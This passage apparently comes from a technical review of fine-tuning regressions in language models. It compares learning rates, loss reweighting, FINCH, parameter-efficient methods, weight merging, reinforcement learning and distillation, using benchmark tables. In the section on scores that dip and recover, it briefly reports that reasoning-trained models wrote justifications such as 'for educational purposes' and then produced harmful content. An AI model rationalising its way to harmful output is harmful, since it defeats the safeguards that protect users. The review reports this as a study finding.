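| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

The learning rate mattered more than the method. With ordinary SFT, models trained at the higher learning rate scored 2.4 points higher on MedCalc than those trained at the lower rate, but 31.1 points lower on general benchmarks. At the higher rate, using TALR instead recovered 12.1 of those 31.1 points.

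The safe rate depends partly on the format of the data. When the training responses contained only a final label, without reasoning, the higher rate also gave a good balance. Lin and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that label-only data has fewer hard tokens, which are tokens the model gives a low probability.

Studies differ on what counts as a low learning rate. *Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (2024) tested rates from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ for instruction tuning of Granite 7B, a base model, and the lowest did best on most benchmarks. That rate is twenty times Lin and colleagues' low rate. GSM8K accuracy rose from 11% to 38% at the lowest rate and to 30% at the highest, so the higher rate reduced the gain but did not cause a regression.

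### Giving hard tokens less weight

TALR, short for token-adaptive loss reweighting, multiplies each token's loss by

weight = max(*p*^(1/τ), 0.01)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. In the version that *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, τ is the median of the average losses of the responses in the batch. With τ at 0.5, the push on the correct token's score changes as follows.

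| Probability of the correct token | Push in ordinary SFT | Weight | Push with TALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Training then concentrates on tokens that the model partly knows. Lin and colleagues attribute most of the general damage to hard tokens, and most tokens in their data were already easy. But the hard tokens included specialised content such as clinical conversion factors, which developers often want the model to learn.

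Prashant, Zhu and colleagues tested this weakness in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) using TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. No model can predict an invented author's name, so the hard tokens are essential. The table shows percent accuracy on the new facts and the average change, in points, across HellaSwag, WinoGrande, IFEval and MMLU. WiSE-FT averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

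| Method | New facts, Qwen3-4B | General change | New facts, Llama-3-8B | General change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 | | 52.8 | |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| SFT, small learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| TALR | 62.5 | −2.5 | 63.3 | −4.8 |
| L2 regularisation | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5 | −15.7 | 80.8 | −20.2 |
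| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

A small learning rate prevented most of the forgetting here too, but the models learned only about half as much. Models trained with TALR forgot more and learned less than those trained with the small rate. Lin and colleagues' advice therefore seems well suited to tasks whose training text the model can already mostly predict, but poorly suited to teaching new facts.

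FINCH, the method that Prashant and colleagues propose, varies the learning rate during training:

learning rate = base rate / √(recent average loss), up to a fixed maximum

The size of the gradient limits how much one training step can change the model's old answers, and the square root of the loss limits the size of the gradient. Dividing the learning rate by that square root therefore keeps the limit on damage about the same throughout training. For example, the rate at a loss of 4 is half the rate at a loss of 1. The proof gives only an upper limit on the damage, so it doesn't show that this schedule is the best one.

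On Qwen3-4B, ordinary SFT lowered MMLU by 19.6 points and FINCH lowered it by 0.8, although both models learned the new facts equally well from the same data. This is strong evidence that narrow data doesn't have to cause a large regression. The comparison may overstate FINCH's advantage, because the team chose the other methods' checkpoints by their accuracy on the new task, regardless of how much they had forgotten. Llama still lost 4.2 points on HellaSwag with FINCH.

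### Scores that dip and then recover

Stopping too early can also make a temporary loss look permanent. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written-out reasoning. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. Over eight passes, many scores outside mathematics dipped, then recovered and rose above the base model's.

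These are the final scores from three schedules, each with 640 training steps.

| Schedule | IFEval | LiveCodeBench v2 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.2 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| All the examples, one pass, batches of 32 | 59.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| About 2,500 examples, eight passes, batches of 32 | 63.4 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| All the examples, eight passes, batches of 256 | 68.9 | 55.1 | 63.3 |

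Training on the same 20,480 examples lowered the IFEval score by 4.4 points under one schedule and raised it by 4.7 under another. The better schedule processed eight times as many examples in total, so it used far more compute. The two schedules with batches of 32 used about the same amount of compute, and repeating a small set worked better on most benchmarks than training once on a large set.

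Ren and colleagues suggest using response length to judge how far training has progressed. Responses grew sharply at first, and the longest ones tended to coincide with the lowest scores, when the models kept exploring unproductive lines of reasoning. Responses then became shorter as the scores recovered. A developer whose model has just started writing very long answers should probably train for longer before blaming the data mixture.

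This advice can conflict with the advice to lower the learning rate. Ren and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times Lin and colleagues' lower rate, and found that a smaller rate gave worse results outside mathematics after a single pass. But when they trained with a constant rate of 10⁻⁴ for 16 passes, scores fell on most benchmarks, including mathematics, and responses grew longer again.

Not every model recovers. InternLM2.5-20B, another base model, ended at 46.9 on IFEval, down from 51.1. All the models also became less safe: they would write a justification such as "for educational purposes" in their reasoning and then produce harmful content.

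The data still made a large difference under a fixed schedule. Qwen3-14B's IFEval score ended at 71.7 after training on the same problems with the reasoning removed, and at 52.8 after training on NuminaMath, a mathematics dataset with lower-quality solutions. Both datasets are entirely mathematics, so a skew toward mathematics can't explain the 19-point gap.

Jin and colleagues had found almost the opposite pattern, in which scores outside the training task peaked early in SFT and then declined. The two studies used different data and models, and they don't show which pattern a new run will follow. Saving and testing several checkpoints would reveal either pattern.

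### Training fewer parameters

Another approach restricts the changes training can make. LoRA does this by adding *BA*, the product of two small matrices, to each weight matrix *W*. Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) instead multiplies *W* by a matrix that can only rotate or reflect, which preserves the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them.

*PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods after SFT on mathematics or medicine. "General" is the average of IFEval, Natural Questions and BIG-Bench Hard. The figures are changes in points from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model.

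| Method | Parameters trained | Mathematics | General | Medicine | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7.61 billion | +15.33 | −12.74 | +7.27 | −12.56 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20 million | +7.17 | −7.75 | +1.55 | −10.91 |
| OFT, block size 32 | 18 million | +11.63 | −2.60 | +2.27 | −4.57 |
| OFT, block size 64 | 36 million | +10.93 | −11.00 | +3.11 | −7.86 |
| PiSSA (a LoRA variant) | 20 million | +9.23 | −22.19 | −20.19 | −28.92 |

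The smaller OFT setting learned more than LoRA and forgot less with a similar number of parameters. But doubling the block size removed most of that advantage on mathematics, and PiSSA did more damage than full fine-tuning, so training few parameters does not by itself prevent damage.

The benefit almost disappeared when Huang and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. After training on mathematics, its general score fell by 13.20 points with full fine-tuning, 12.30 with OFT and 16.46 with LoRA. LoRA also made this model worse at mathematics.

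Some of these losses may be format failures. The general tests used a context length of 1,024 tokens, and a model trained on long mathematical solutions could easily reach that limit before giving an answer.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics instead raised Qwen's general score by 1.3 to 1.9 points, whether with LoRA, OFT or full fine-tuning. With all three methods, mathematics improved at least as much as it had under SFT with LoRA or OFT. Reinforcement learning on medicine still lowered the general score by 3.75 points with full fine-tuning and 4.17 with LoRA, but left it about the same with OFT. In most of these comparisons, the type of training mattered more than the number of parameters trained.

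### Merging with an earlier checkpoint

A developer who still has the starting checkpoint can average it with the fine-tuned model, one weight at a time:

merged weight = (1 − α) × starting weight + α × fine-tuned weight

If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.30, setting α to 0.6 gives 0.26. Merging needs no further training, so the developer can test several values of α. Both models must have the same architecture, and the method normally works only when one was trained from the other or both were trained from the same recent checkpoint.

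*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compares many remedies for regressions after reinforcement learning from human feedback and finds this kind of averaging particularly effective. It also proposes heterogeneous model averaging, which gives each group of layers its own α and searches for the values that maximise reward while holding the alignment tax constant. In tests on OpenLLaMA-3B and Mistral-7B, this balanced reward and alignment tax better than a single α for the whole model.

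PEFT-Arena offers a reason why averaging can help. SFT often moves the weights past a point that better balances the new task and general ability. Huang and colleagues found such points by moving step by step from the fine-tuned weights back toward the original ones.

Other recent results for WiSE-FT are less encouraging. In Lin and colleagues' tests at the lower learning rate, it had the best general score of any method, 72.7%, but scored only 19.8% on MedCalc, against 53.4% for ordinary SFT. In Prashant and colleagues' tests, it learned the new facts almost fully but forgot more than ordinary SFT, with a 50-point fall on IFEval for Llama. This is surprising because WiSE-FT averages the original and fine-tuned weights, which should normally keep the model closer to the original. The settings were selected for the new task alone, which may have favoured a fine-tuned model with severe damage.

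Merging can also fix one fault and introduce others. In *Can Continual Pretraining Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, 2026), merging restored instruction following in medical models for German-speaking healthcare, but the merged models sometimes mixed languages and gave wordier answers.

### Reinforcement learning as a repair

The methods described so far limit the damage during training or partly undo it. A later training stage can instead try to restore the lost skill. In CantoneseLLM's larger model, reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss.

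Jin and colleagues tested this by running SFT on reasoning data, then reinforcement learning on mathematics. These are scores for Qwen-2.5-7B, starting with the SFT checkpoint that did best outside mathematics.

| Benchmark | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 33.93 | 32.80 | 33.92 |
| IFEval | 61.37 | 52.13 | 52.31 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.14 | 65.71 | 71.43 |
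| SuperGPQA | 27.65 | 26.42 | 32.10 |
| Safety | 74.50 | 70.10 | 72.90 |
| TruthfulQA | 66.96 | 59.50 | 65.20 |
| **Average** | **55.26** | **51.11** | **54.64** |

The average recovered 85% of its loss, but IFEval recovered only 0.18 of 9.24 points. The reward came from mathematics problems, so it did little to retrain the model to follow detailed instructions. Stopping SFT earlier would have preserved the IFEval score but lowered the mathematics average by about 3 points.

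Reinforcement learning may help because many problems have several correct solutions. In the card game with a target of 24, SFT trains the model only on the written solution, which makes other valid equations less likely. Rewarding any correct equation removes that penalty.

In the card game, reinforcement learning recovered lost accuracy only when it began between SFT checkpoints 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training-rule hands. Jin and colleagues explain that training needs a balance of successes and failures, because the rewards give little information about what to change if almost all attempts fail or almost all succeed.

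ZTE's results show the value of including examples of the damaged skill in the reinforcement learning data. Of the roughly 53,000 examples used for *NebulaExp-8B*, 14,500 tested instruction following. Training raised the IFEval score from 77.08 to 80.96, recovering 70% of the gap to Qwen3-8B's 82.62. However, the average score rose by only 0.86 points, and training lowered the AutoLogi score from 81.08 to 78.14.

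### Learning from a teacher's corrections

On-policy distillation uses the same KL loss as self-distillation, but the teacher is a separate, finished model that is not given an example answer. The method doesn't need a program that can check answers. ZTE used it on its reasoning model, which followed instructions poorly after SFT.

The model being trained, called the student, learns from text it generated itself, so the corrections apply to its own mistakes. In SFT, it trains only on other models' text.

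ZTE used about 4,000 instruction-following prompts. The best teacher was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | SFT checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 69.00 | 80.14 | 83.40 | 87.75 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 57.58 | 57.58 | 53.04 | 66.67 |
| AIME'25 | 59.04 | 62.37 | 62.37 | 72.37 |
| MATH-500 | 96.80 | 96.40 | 97.20 | 97.80 |
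| C-Eval | 31.12 | 49.79 | 66.73 | 83.28 |
| MMLU-Redux | 69.75 | 74.82 | 84.89 | 90.15 |
| **Average** | **63.88** | **70.18** | **74.61** | **83.00** |

The IFEval score rose by 14.40 points and the average by 10.73 compared with the SFT checkpoint. The gains in the paper's abstract are smaller, at 3.26 and 4.43 points, because they are for distillation compared with reinforcement learning.

C-Eval accounts for 55% of the rise in the average. The SFT checkpoint scored 31.12 on it, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, while ZTE's other model, built from the same base, scored 82.91 after SFT. The reasoning model probably still had most of the knowledge C-Eval tests but failed to give usable answers. ZTE also suggests that the teacher's probabilities passed on some knowledge, but 4,000 instruction-following prompts seem unlikely to teach a model that much about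 Chinese school and professional subjects.

GPQA-Diamond fell by 4.54 points, perhaps because the model's answers became more concise. The AIME'25 gain is doubtful because another table in the paper gives 70.83 for what appears to be the same SFT checkpoint, which is higher than the score after distillation.

ZTE contrasts its 4,000 prompts with 53,000 for reinforcement learning, but the 53,000 were used to train the other model. Reinforcement learning on the reasoning model used 8,000 examples, including 4,000 on instruction following. The difference in results is therefore probably due more to the training method than to the amount of data.

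A teacher the same size as the student worked better than a much larger one. Qwen3-8B raised the student's IFEval score to 82.24, while a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters raised it to 74.81. ZTE recommends a teacher that is strong at the target skill and similar to the student. A developer who still has the checkpoint from before a regression might therefore use it as the teacher, though ZTE did not test this.

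### Remedies compared on the same models

Thede and colleagues tested changes to the data and changes to the training on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using the same broad set of measurements for both. They measured performance on legal tasks and forgetting elsewhere.

For the data comparison, they replaced the legal mixture with an equally large sample of the Tülu 3 data and kept the training settings the same. The general data didn't consistently reduce forgetting:

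- Mathematics and reasoning got slightly worse, but the models coped better with reworded questions.
- The models refused unsafe requests less often, but their answers left out less relevant information.
- Instruction following fell slightly, but the models kept to a required output format more reliably.

Removing the general examples from the legal mixture also had mixed effects.

The training comparison varied the strength of merging and the rank of LoRA, which sets how many parameters LoRA trains. Merging used TIES, which keeps only the largest weight changes. With both remedies and across model families, settings that kept the model closer to the original reduced forgetting but lost part of the legal improvement.

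FINCH and the smaller OFT setting show that a better balance is sometimes possible, but the evidence for each comes from only a few models and tasks. In the data comparison, Thede and colleagues swapped one broad mixture for another and did not add examples chosen to repair a particular loss. Their mixed results are evidence that general data is not a universal remedy, but they don't show whether adding a missing format would repair the task that needs it.
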